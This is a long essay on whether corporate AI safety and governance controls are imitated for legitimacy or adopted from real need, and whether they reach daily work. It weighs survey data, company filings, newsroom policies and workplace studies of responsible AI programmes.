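The most common obstacle in the AI studies is that specialists lack authority. They can write a template and explain it to every team, but a product manager with a deadline can ignore it.

Turnover can help or hinder an imitated control in becoming real. It helped in Tilcsik's agency because the officials who lost influence were the ones who resisted the system. If the insurer's governance manager leaves first, her successor may inherit a policy without knowing which of its rules anyone follows. Reorganisation can do similar damage. Ali and colleagues interviewed AI ethics workers for a 2023 study and found that frequent reshuffling of teams made them lose the knowledge and relationships their work depended on.

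Cost cuts may remove the people who apply a policy but leave the policy in place. In March 2023 the technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers put the company's AI principles into products. The team had already shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven before the layoffs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said it was still investing in the field, so the work may have moved elsewhere. But a specialist who helps other people follow a rule is easier to cut than the rule, because outsiders are less likely to notice her absence.

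The process also takes time, and outside interest may fade before it is complete. H. Jeff Smith's *Managing Privacy* (1994), a study of American companies before most had privacy officers, found that executives let privacy practices drift until an outside threat forced them to react. If the insurer needs three years to build its review into the claims software and customers stop sending questionnaires after one, the governance manager will have to defend the remaining work alone. Standards and professions can keep a practice going when outside interest fades, as Perkmann and Spicer found with quality programmes.

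### The problem of studying survivors

Researchers are more likely to write about a hollow policy that became real than about one that stayed hollow, because there is less to tell when nothing changes. The process may therefore look more common and more reliable than it is. Bamberger and Mulligan selected their privacy officers for being leaders, and Tilcsik described a case in which a ritual had become reality.

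Suppose 100 insurers copy the same review policy and 70 of them hire a committed specialist. Ten of those 70 end up with a review that governs the work, and none of the other 30 do. A researcher who visits only the ten successes will find a committed specialist at every one and may conclude that hiring one makes a policy real. But the other 60 insurers that hired a specialist failed, so in this example a specialist is necessary but not sufficient.

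The case studies can therefore show that recoupling is possible and what it looks like from inside, but not how likely it is. Larger samples are less encouraging. In Westphal and Zajac's study of executive incentive plans, for instance, companies left more than half of the plans unused. To properly estimate how likely recoupling is for AI policies, researchers would have to pick a group of companies when they adopt a policy and follow all of them, including those whose specialists resign.

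Researchers would also have to follow companies for long enough to see whether imitated controls become real. In the agency Tilcsik studied, recruits took much more than a year to gain influence. Researchers who surveyed the agency in its first year would have found a budgeting system that nobody in charge used, and could easily have concluded that it was a permanent sham.

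## Whether imitation or real need drives adoption

A copied control can become a real one, but at first the company's staff may not know its purpose. If the insurer set its payment limit after overpaying a few claims, someone there knows what the limit is for. If it copied the limit from a competitor's policy, perhaps nobody knows, and nobody will object when a manager raises it to €5,000. It therefore matters why companies are adopting AI controls so quickly.

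When many companies adopt AI safety controls at about the same time, they may be copying one another, as in Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's bandwagon model, or they may all be responding to the same change. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many companies soon had staff using software that can invent facts or leak data. These companies might have adopted controls around then even if they had never heard of one another. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain.

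### Why a rising curve fits both explanations

Suppose 5 of 100 insurers have an internal policy on AI agents in one year, and 20, 50, 80 and 95 have one in the following four years. Imitation could produce this curve, because adoption would be slow at first, when there are few insurers to copy, and slow again at the end, when few are left without a policy. Need could also produce it. If agents get cheaper every year and each insurer adopts a policy in the month it buys its first agent, a few will adopt early, most in the middle and a few late.

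To tell whether need or imitation drives adoption, researchers have to look at which companies adopt, not just how many. Suppose half of 200 insurers use AI agents, and a consultancy advises half of the users and half of the non-users. If need drives adoption, perhaps 80 of the 100 users and only 10 of the non-users have a policy, whoever advises them. If the consultancy drives adoption, perhaps 80 of its 100 clients and only 10 of the other insurers have one, whether or not they use agents. The total is 90 insurers in both cases.

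Westphal and Zajac could run this kind of test on share buybacks because companies disclose who sits on their boards. Companies rarely publish full lists of their AI systems or advisers, so the evidence on AI is mostly indirect.

Near-identical wording in two insurers' AI policies suggests copying, though insurers with the same problem may also write similar rules. A control that doesn't fit the company's systems is better evidence of copying. If an insurer buys its AI agent from a vendor, but its policy requires staff to inspect training data they can't see and sets no limit on payments, the policy probably came from a company that builds models.

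Both explanations can also be true of the same company. The insurer may need a control because its agent pays claims, and may copy another company's control because it doesn't know of a better one.

### The BCG and MIT Sloan surveys

The consultancy BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* have surveyed companies about responsible AI since 2022. That year, 52% of respondents had a responsible AI programme, and 85% of 1,221 respondents were implementing one in 2025. The share with a fully mature programme rose only from 16% to 25%. BCG concludes that most organisations are adopting responsible AI superficially, with policies and basic training but little testing.

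This is what one would expect if companies wanted the approval that a programme brings. But the figures also fit companies that are still dealing with a recent problem. Nearly a third of the programmes were less than a year old in 2025, and another 40% were between one and three years old. Mature programmes made up about 31% of the total in 2022 (16 out of 52) and 29% in 2025 (25 out of 85). One might have expected their share to fall further with so many new programmes.

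The maturity figures are unreliable, however. BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research* (2022), the press release for the first survey, put the share with comprehensive programmes at 25%, not 16%. BCG (2023) then reported that the share of responsible AI "leaders" had risen from 16% to 29% in one year. If "leader" and "fully mature" mean the same thing, the share has fallen since 2023, and BCG's later article leaves out the peak. If not, the reported rise from 16% to 25% may not be real. The adoption figures have a similar but smaller problem, since "implementing" a programme may require less than having one.

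In the 2025 survey, 87% of answers also named internal bodies as primarily holding the organisation accountable for its use of AI, while 7.5% named external regulators. This counts against the idea that companies adopt controls mainly because regulators force them to. BCG finds the result surprising and suggests that visible failures of generative AI made the risks feel real, noting that a public database of AI incidents recorded 51% more of them in 2025 than the year before. In an earlier wave, BCG (2023) found that 53% of organisations relied entirely on AI tools from other companies and that such tools accounted for 55% of AI-related failures, which also gives some support to the view that real need drives adoption.

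The 87% is equally consistent with imitation. Boards are internal bodies, but a director who saw an AI committee at one company may ask for one at the next, and a board may also be passing on pressure from a regulator. The question was about accountability rather than the reason for adopting a programme, and BCG's examples of internal sources include customer feedback, which comes from outside.

### AI risks in company filings

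Company filings cover far more companies than surveys do, and companies can face legal penalties for false statements in them. In the United States, listed companies describe their main risks each year on a form called the 10-K. According to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), a release from The Conference Board, a business research group, the share of S&P 500 companies that reported AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The 2024 figure was 58%, and the definition of AI included robotics and automation, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025). The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* puts the share at 83% by December 2025.

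Reporting a risk isn't the same as adopting a control, but the timing of the reports is still informative. In 2023, 88% of the companies had not yet reported an AI risk, and about half of those did so in 2024. Of the 42% that remained, only a third reported one by August 2025. If companies were copying one another, the remaining ones should have reported faster as they had more examples to copy. A large increase followed by smaller ones looks more like a response to a single event.

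The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) finds a clear turning point at about the same time, after 2023, among 350 large European companies. For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 British annual reports. The share of reports mentioning an AI risk rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025.

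However, companies may have been responding to something other than a new risk of their own. The curve would jump in the same way if every large law firm told its clients in the same winter to add a paragraph on AI. The American securities regulator was also warning companies about misleading statements on AI in this period. Companies that had not reported a risk by 2024 may also have had the least to report, which would slow the curve even if imitation were strong.

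It helps to compare companies' disclosure of AI risks with their exposure to those risks. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched the 10-K filings of more than 7,000 American companies. In the filings for 2024, 43% of companies mentioned AI in the section on risks. About 26% of all companies, or around 60% of those that reported an AI risk, mentioned AI there but not in the section that describes their business.

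Companies can have innocent reasons for disclosing AI risks without mentioning AI in their business section, even though it looks like copying. That section covers a company's main products and operations, so an insurer that uses an AI agent for small claims might well leave it out. A company can also face AI risks without using AI. The energy technology company Baker Hughes, for example, warned that attackers were using AI to make cyberattacks more sophisticated.

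Jaworski and Sutton have a better measure, because they recorded both whether a report described the company's own use of AI and whether it mentioned an AI risk. In the energy sector both rates were low in 2025, at 21% and 20%, as the need-driven explanation predicts. The stock market segments are harder to explain by need:

| Reports in 2025 | Describe the company's own AI use | Mention an AI risk |
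|---|---|---|
| London's Main Market | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| AIM, a market for smaller companies | 30.4% | 6.4% |

If risk mentions depended only on AI use, about 32% of the AIM reports should have mentioned a risk. Jaworski and Sutton think the gap probably reflects AIM's lighter governance rules, along with differences in size and resources. So disclosure seems to depend on outside scrutiny as well as on how the company uses AI. The AIM figure comes from only 171 reports, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

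Disclosure also takes little effort. Only 4.3% of the British reports in 2025 contained what Jaworski and Sutton classed as substantive disclosure of AI risk, meaning a specific mechanism plus concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. More demanding commitments have spread much less. Morrison (2026), in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*, summarises a review of more than 3,000 American companies by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. Only 245, about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI, and disclosures about AI governance were concentrated in a few industries, particularly information technology. One would expect companies in these industries to need board oversight soonest, although an imitated practice could also spread within an industry first.

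### Guidelines at Germany's largest companies

The 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, are useful to compare because they are all large and face the same European law. For *Towards AI Governance in DAX40* (2026), Obermann, Lupp and Wilkens collected 95 public documents and sorted the companies by what they had published about AI ethics.

Obermann and colleagues found no public guideline at 21 companies, though six of these mentioned internal ones. Eight had what they call symbolic-technical guidelines, which list principles such as transparency with little explanation. The other 11 had comprehensive guidelines, which also covered effects on employees and the organisation and explained how the company would apply them. "Symbolic" refers to how little the text explains. The researchers did not examine whether any company follows its guidelines, so a company with symbolic-technical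 guidelines could have excellent controls.

More than half of Germany's most prominent companies had published no AI guideline two years after ChatGPT appeared, so imitation does not seem to have made publishing one standard practice. Obermann and colleagues searched in late 2023 and again in late 2024, after the EU AI Act had entered into force, and the two sets of documents did not differ significantly. Neither imitation nor the new law seems to have much changed what companies published that year, though internal rules may have changed.

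Need explains part of the pattern. Electronics and software companies, whose products often contain AI, were especially well represented among those with comprehensive guidelines. SAP, Infineon and Deutsche Telekom all had them. But companies within the same industry also differed. In finance, Allianz and Commerzbank had comprehensive guidelines, Deutsche Bank's were less comprehensive, and the reinsurers Munich Re and Hannover Re had published none. Obermann and colleagues suggest that a tradition of giving works councils a say in decisions may have helped in the car industry, where BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen all had comprehensive guidelines. Those three may also have watched one another closely, but the study didn't measure whether any company had copied another's text.

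### Similar wording in AI policies

Newsrooms wrote many AI policies in a short time, and researchers have checked them for copied text. In *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2025) compared the guidelines of 52 news organisations, mostly in Western Europe and North America. According to The Journalist's Resource, they used software to break each document into five-word blocks, then assessed how similar the documents were. They found that publishers had begun to converge on points such as transparency and human supervision. In the abstract, they argue that this similarity is probably explained by isomorphism, DiMaggio and Powell's term for organisations growing alike.

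This overlap is uncertain evidence of imitation. Only about two-fifths of the documents were in English, and the researchers used software to translate the rest, which could create or hide shared phrases. Every newsroom also risks publishing something a chatbot made up, so requiring an editor to check the text is an obvious response. Becker and colleagues stress that national and organisational differences still mattered.

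The way the guidelines were written is more suggestive of imitation. In the Reuters Institute interview *AI newsroom guidelines look very similar, says researcher who studied them*, the researcher says he became suspicious because the guidelines were so alike and had appeared so quickly. His own interviews showed that an editor-in-chief or a parent company had often written them without consulting journalists. An editor who doesn't ask how reporters use AI can't fit a policy to their work, and will probably rely on someone else's. Only 8% of the 52 policies stated how the organisation would enforce them, but that doesn't show the rest were copied, because an original policy can also omit enforcement.

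Newer methods compare meaning instead of exact words. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026), a study of universities and business schools, represents each AI policy's content as a list of numbers and calculates how close the lists are. This catches rules that have been copied and reworded, but it also gives a high score to two policies that independently address the same problem, so it is a worse test of copying than matching five-word blocks. *AI Policy in Practice* (2025) offers some evidence against uniformity. It compared organisations' policies with international legislation and found divergence as well as convergence in how they handle bias, privacy and accountability.

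The evidence of copying is even weaker for company filings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that boilerplate language was common in the filings they read closely from 50 companies, but did not measure it systematically. Jaworski and Sutton classed only about 11% of British disclosures as text that could appear unchanged in any report. Most disclosures named a specific area of risk but did not explain what the company was doing about it.

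### The market for AI governance advice

Consultants, who help set management fashions, have a large market for technology advice. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Source Global that clients will spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026. About $140 billion of this is for advice on new technology, including AI. Only part of that can concern safety controls, but the article lists advice on getting employees to use AI "productively and responsibly" among the sources of growth.

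Audit firms sell a related service, assurance, in which they check a client's AI system or the controls around it. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025), an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk, describes Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC as racing to develop such services, much as they earlier moved into checking environmental and social reports. Hundreds of British firms already offered some form of AI assurance. These providers were often AI developers, which raises doubts about their independence. The large audit firms have a similar problem because they partner with many of the biggest AI vendors.

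These firms also publish surveys about how unprepared companies are, which can persuade managers that their own company has the kind of performance gap Abrahamson described. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), from an accounting and consulting group, calls its version the "AI proof gap" and ends with five questions for executives. One is whether the company could produce auditable evidence of how its AI systems make decisions. A company that answers no to any of them is in the gap, and very few could honestly answer yes to all five.

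Publications then repeat the numbers with little checking. When the audit firm Schellman announced a survey in July 2026, *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026), an article in an accounting magazine, reprinted most of the press release, including the headline, on the same day. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026), a Thomson Reuters article, cites the share of S&P 500 companies that report AI risks, 72%, as a reason for other companies to act, and advises companies to compare themselves with their sector and regional peers.

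None of this shows that the advice is wrong or that surveys cause many purchases. Clients are also becoming more sceptical. Source Global found that 55% of clients planned to use the Big Four more over the next 12 months, down from 80% a year earlier, and that only one in three called an IT project overseen by outside advisers wholly successful.

### Two surveys of audit readiness

Two surveys from spring 2026 appear to contradict each other. Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) found that 74% of respondents believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit. Grant Thornton's *A widening 'AI proof gap' is emerging* reported that 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass one.

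Most of the contradiction comes from the wording. Grant Thornton's 78% includes everyone who was not "very confident", which leaves 22% who were. A manager who was fairly confident would count as lacking confidence in that survey and as audit-ready in Schellman's. If another 52% were fairly confident, the total would be 74%, the same as Schellman's figure. Grant Thornton also asked about an independent audit within 90 days, while Schellman asked about an audit today. The extra time should have made people more confident, so it doesn't help to explain why Grant Thornton found less confidence.

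The samples differed too:

| | Schellman | Grant Thornton |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 525 people in the US involved in evaluating, deploying, securing or governing AI | 950 senior business leaders in the US |
| Main jobs | Selected departments and roles | 41% operations, 33% finance, 25% IT |
| Dates | April–May 2026 | February–March 2026 |

Schellman's respondents were partly assessing their own work, and a person's job can strongly affect such answers. In Grant Thornton's survey, 39% of chief information and technology officers thought their workforce was fully ready for AI, but only 7% of chief operating officers did.

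Both firms also describe opinions as if they were test results. Schellman's headline continues "Only 27% Actually Are", but the 27% is the share of respondents who called their own programme fully mature, and no auditor checked their ratings. Grant Thornton writes that organisations with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass an audit, but its survey found that they were ten times more likely to be very confident of passing. The firm says in its press release that it uses "audit" only in a conceptual sense.

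Schellman's own data contained better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents had a formal AI governance policy. Since 74% thought they could pass an audit, at least 17% must have thought they could pass without a policy, which is one of the first things an auditor would ask to see. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) argues that auditors, regulators and customers increasingly want proof that a governance programme works. Schellman sells ISO 42001 certification, so it benefits if companies agree.

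The surveys are flawed but contain some evidence of need. Schellman found agents in live use at 78% of organisations with mature governance, compared with 22% of those still developing theirs. In Grant Thornton's survey, 74% of leaders whose companies had fully integrated AI were very confident about an audit, compared with 7% of those still piloting it. Both firms conclude that good governance helps companies adopt AI faster. The reverse is at least as plausible, because a company that runs agents every day has more reason to control them. Respondents who are proud of their company's AI may also rate everything about it highly. Insurers don't fit the pattern very well. Grant Thornton's *Insurance insights 2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that they had spread AI across their business more than average, but only 24% were very confident about an audit.

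### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

An adviser's own use of AI can show whether it applies the kind of controls it sells. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte's Australian firm would partly refund the A$440,000 it had received for a government report. The report reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that the report cited research that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI system. It did not say that the system had caused the errors, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

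Language models are known to invent references, and a reviewer can find these by looking up each source. An outside reader caught the errors after publication, so it seems that either nobody at Deloitte was responsible for checking the sources or the person responsible didn't do it properly.

The case is some evidence that a firm can know what good controls look like and not apply them under deadline. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because reports with correct references don't make the news. It also concerns Deloitte's Australian firm, while the partner who promoted AI assurance to the *Financial Times* worked in Britain. A client choosing an adviser could reasonably ask how the adviser checks its own AI-assisted work and request a recent example.

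### How much imitation explains

The evidence doesn't support a percentage. To calculate one, researchers would need to know which companies use which AI systems and who advises them, as in the example of the 200 insurers.

Companies probably adopted AI safety controls at around the same time mostly because they were all reacting to ChatGPT's release. Disclosure jumped in the United States, Britain and continental Europe within about two years of the release, and most responsible AI programmes date from the same period. The more demanding measures, such as board oversight and comprehensive guidelines, are most common in industries that work closely with AI. If companies were mainly imitating each other, these measures would probably have spread further by now, particularly among companies as visible as the DAX 40.

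Imitation and shared advice probably influence what companies write, and whether they publish it, more than which controls they adopt. Newsroom policies resemble one another more than one would expect if editors had written them independently, and smaller British companies that use AI rarely mention its risks where the rules are lighter. Statements are also easier to copy than controls, since an insurer can copy a competitor's statement of principles in an afternoon but can't copy its payment system.

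Imitation may matter most at an earlier stage, when companies decide whether to adopt AI. Grant Thornton found that competitors' moves were the biggest external pressure on companies to adopt it. If the insurer bought its agent because a rival had one, its need for controls is real but resulted from copying. It would also have bought the agent without a clear purpose for it, which makes it harder to decide what the agent should not be allowed to do.

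## Whether AI policies reach daily work

Once a company has copied a rule on human review, its staff need time, training and some reason to follow it. Public documents and surveys cover thousands of companies but rarely show how employees such as claims handlers do their daily work. A few researchers have watched people at work, usually in a single company.

### What companies publish

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that companies report strategies and committees much more often than the controls their staff would use:

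| What the company reports | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

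The last figure, for a kind of inventory, comes to about 80 companies.

Like the study's 13% for formal frameworks, these figures mostly measure what companies disclose. A language model searched annual reports, governance web pages and published policies, and marked anything unclear as "insufficient information". Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The 87.6% of companies with no reported policy on human oversight therefore include some that said they had none and others that didn't mention one.

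Companies also have more reason to publish some controls than others. Investors ask about strategy and the board, but few outsiders ask for a register of models, and a security officer may prefer to keep the register private. The share of companies publishing each control could fall in this way even if most companies had every control in the table.

Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, 28.7% also reported a policy on human oversight. The study's totals imply that about 6% of the other companies did. Assessing a system may make a company think about who should be able to overrule it, or some companies may publish more about everything. Independent resources for AI ethics were reported by 16.4% of companies worth $50 billion or more and 6% of the smallest. Large companies have more staff and longer annual reports, and both may contribute to the difference.

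### What AI managers at large companies report

Surveys can cover rules that companies don't publish. In September, EY (2026) released a survey of senior AI executives and presented it as evidence of a governance gap. The 202 respondents worked at American public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

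*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, an adviser's summary of the main results (Neely, 2026), reports that 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. A deployment deadline had overridden governance at least once at 47% of the companies, and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects.

EY's 98% is hard to compare with the 12.4% of companies that publicly report a policy on human oversight. EY asked very large American companies whether they had any formal policy, while the 12.4% covers one specific rule in documents from around the world. Schellman's survey in the spring found a formal policy at only 57% of organisations, so EY's figure may apply only to the largest companies. Because nearly all the companies in EY's survey have a policy, knowing that a company has one also doesn't help identify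 which of them apply it.

The 26% figure is probably too low. Managers can report only the blind spots they know about, so a company with a weak scanning tool and several agents it has never noticed could easily be among the other 74%.

The 47% comes closest to measuring policy–practice decoupling, and senior managers have little reason to exaggerate it. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes it as the share of respondents who know that their organisation bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. The figure leaves out bypasses that respondents never heard about, and it counts an organisation that bypassed governance once the same as one that does so every month. It can also miss processes too weak to need bypassing. If the invented insurer's risk committee approved every agent within an hour, a manager could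 truthfully report no bypasses.

Some policies don't reach daily work because the work has changed since they were written. EconoTimes reports that 91% of the companies used agentic AI, and that 49% of those companies had not tailored their governance framework to it. For example, an insurer's chatbot policy may forbid staff to paste customer records into chatbots, and staff may obey it, but the policy sets no limit on how much an AI agent can pay.

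Neely also reports that 92% of companies that put deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells such reviews. Jackson and McLain (2026), in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, discuss the survey for EY's assurance practice, where McLain is a deputy leader for AI. A careful reviewer will find some problem in almost any system, so the 92% would be more informative with a measure of severity. The changed decisions are better evidence, because a company usually gives up time or money when it alters a launch.

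### Who knows how to stop an agent

ISACA (2026), a professional association that trains and certifies IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and related jobs. It asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Of those polled, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer.

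In a more reassuring survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 65% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, EconoTimes reports.

The two results are closer than they look, because about 82% of the ISACA respondents who gave an estimate said an hour or less. Many of those who gave no estimate may work at companies with a good stop switch that an auditor has never had to use. But a senior leader may also believe the company has a switch because a policy mentions one, and neither answer shows that anyone has tested it. The insurer would learn more by checking whether the manager on duty on a Sunday evening knows how to halt the agent.

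ISACA also asked whether organisations require staff to disclose when AI has created or substantially helped with a piece of work, and whether they enforce that rule. Only 18% of respondents said their organisation required disclosure and enforced it, while 20% said it required disclosure but did not enforce it consistently. Enforcement was therefore inconsistent at slightly more than half of the organisations that had the rule. This rule may be unusually easy to ignore, though, because colleagues often can't tell whether a person or AI wrote a memo.

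Many managers at large companies also doubt that their staff follow the rules. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 45% believed their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, and 32% believed that staff used AI in ways the compliance team would not approve. These are beliefs about other people, but one respondent, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company, admitted uploading company information to an AI app and added, "I understand the security implications." A security course would be unlikely to change this manager's behavior, since the manager already claimed to understand the risks.

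More than half of the respondents also said that their teams' AI could act without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. This doesn't necessarily break a policy, because a company may have decided that monitoring is enough. In the EY and Oxford Economics survey, only 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Of these organisations, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. If controls were measured only by counting approvals, these organisations would rank below a company that approves every payment and monitors nothing.

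The better-equipped organisations also reported better results. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of the better-equipped group said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. However, the better-equipped group was only about 105 organisations, or 6% of the sample, and they were judging their own controls.

The surveys differ most in whom they asked:

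| Survey | Respondents | Possible interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies | EY sells assurance |
| EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026 | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | EY sells advice and assurance |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 audit, security and governance professionals | ISACA trains and certifies people for this work |
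| Vanson Bourne, November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at large companies | Pogorelec quotes the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy, but names no sponsor |

Every organisation in the last column could gain from a finding that controls are weak, as the sellers who ran earlier surveys did. This is a reason to distrust the headlines, but it doesn't explain why respondents would admit that controls were bypassed or that they didn't know how to stop a system. The responses to ISACA's survey probably deserve the most weight on daily practice, because its respondents include people who check and run the controls.

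Companies also seem quicker to approve AI than to decide who may stop it. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that 75% of boards in Grant Thornton's survey had approved major AI investments, but 48% had not set expectations for governing AI. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a March poll of technology companies, found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* reports that in the same poll of 500 leaders, only half of the companies let ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe projects. Many technology companies build AI, so the two figures from EY's poll may not apply to a company that buys it.

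### Twenty-two hours at one organisation

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to a responsible AI (RAI) programme at a technology organisation. The governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules and wanted project teams across the organisation to use them. Between April and November 2023, the researchers observed about 22 hours of work across three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four sessions in which a governance specialist worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and spoke informally with developers.

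Project teams largely ignored the templates for assessing a system's risks. One developer said she would use them only if she had to. One team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist filling in a different template, for system design, completed the part on data sources because it helped with her immediate task, but skipped the sections on fairness and validation.

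Clients would find it hard to detect that last practice, because the assessment they received would be complete, and its answers might be sensible, even though it had come too late to influence the product. If the insurer bought its agent from such a company, it might file the assessment as evidence of its own care.

Members of the governance team coached staff, explained the purpose of each step and followed up on progress. Yet in the project meetings to which teams invited them, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

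Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate responsible AI with racial or gender bias. A project that didn't involve race or gender then seemed safe to them, even if it threatened people's privacy. An engineer working on the insurer's lost-luggage claims could make the same mistake and overlook the passports in customers' photographs.

This case only partly fits Meyer and Rowan's account, in which managers protect a policy by not looking closely at the work. The governance team did look closely, and it kept trying to change what it saw. The developer's remark suggests that she didn't think the assessment was compulsory, so the programme may have lacked authority more than sincerity. Teams gave priority to client deadlines, which were compulsory.

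The study covers one organisation. The researchers observed meetings and working sessions but not the rest of the day, and they could take notes but not make recordings. They were also there to help improve the programme, so they may have paid more attention to its failures. The staff they observed were building AI systems, whereas a claims handler encounters controls while using an AI system. The handler has less influence over the system but may see the customer's complaint.

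Nahar and colleagues then tested whether they could make the risks feel more relevant. They used a language model to write stories about harm from the system that a participant was working on. In their opening example, maintenance software keeps delaying repairs to an accessible lift because only one employee uses it. Among 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary stories, and they found five times as many new categories of harm.

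The study measured how people thought during an exercise, not whether they later changed a product, but it suggests that some of the indifference came from how the programme presented risk. The insurer could try something similar by opening its training with the story of a customer who lost €900 because nobody looked at her photographs.

### A platform that staff worked around

Eight months may be too short for a programme to take hold. Thuis and Levina (2025), in *Striving for Responsible AI*, studied a European telecommunications company for three years. The company created a governance officer role and an ethical council, and saw its AI development platform as a key part of AI governance. Such a platform could, for example, block the launch of a model that has no named owner, which a template cannot do.

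Staff often did not use the platform as intended. They carried out governance tasks outside it with simpler tools, which Thuis and Levina call shadow tools. A manager who counted only the platform's records would have underestimated how much governance was taking place. She would also have lost the ability to enforce rules automatically, because a spreadsheet can record that a model has no owner but can't stop its launch.

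Companies can get people to follow a rule by building it into software, but only if the software is easier to use than the alternative or people can't avoid it. The insurer's claims handlers can't easily avoid the screen where they confirm denials, but they could avoid a separate governance website for years.

At the telecommunications company, staff achieved through discussion much of what the platform was supposed to do. They met often to review models, attended workshops and developed standards for regulating themselves. Thuis and Levina found that these practices spread shared norms and helped close the gap between the policy and daily work.

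Coaching and explanation had achieved much less in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed. The telecommunications company had more time, and its review meetings were about particular models. Either difference could explain its better result, but two organisations are too few to tell. The insurer could test the second explanation cheaply by having its handlers meet each week to discuss denials they disagreed about.

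### Progress and obstacles in 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. It found progress over that period. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts improvised tests for unfair results, or teams ran them only after a public incident. From 2023, many practitioners described established procedures. Some employers judged staff partly on the quality of their documentation.

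Companies also seem to have made their internal policies firmer. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akbar and colleagues, which found organisations turning voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Other studies found that leading companies had added responsible AI criteria to their procurement. These criteria matter to deployers because they have most of their influence over a vendor before they sign the contract.

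Some of the apparent progress could come from researchers talking to different people each year. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing 26 practitioners in 2020 and returning to the same people in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which is good evidence of a change in attitudes but weaker evidence of what they did at work.

The obstacles have lasted throughout the period. More than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. More than 120 also found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, even when responsible AI was their job, and more than 100 found the available tools and guidelines too abstract. These counts don't measure how many companies have each problem, because they include studies where the problem came up in a single interview as well as studies where it was central.

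In Jacques Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, the executives broadly agreed that their companies had policies on responsible AI. But organisations still struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies had published, mainly because these did not correspond to particular stages of the work. For example, a rule that requires fairness "throughout the life of the system" does not specify what staff should do at each stage.

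Legal duties did not reliably solve the problem either. A few of the studies looked at finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or expert staff for it. This resembles the empty compliance that Edelman found in American workplaces, although a shortage of experts would produce the same result even if no one wished to avoid the law.

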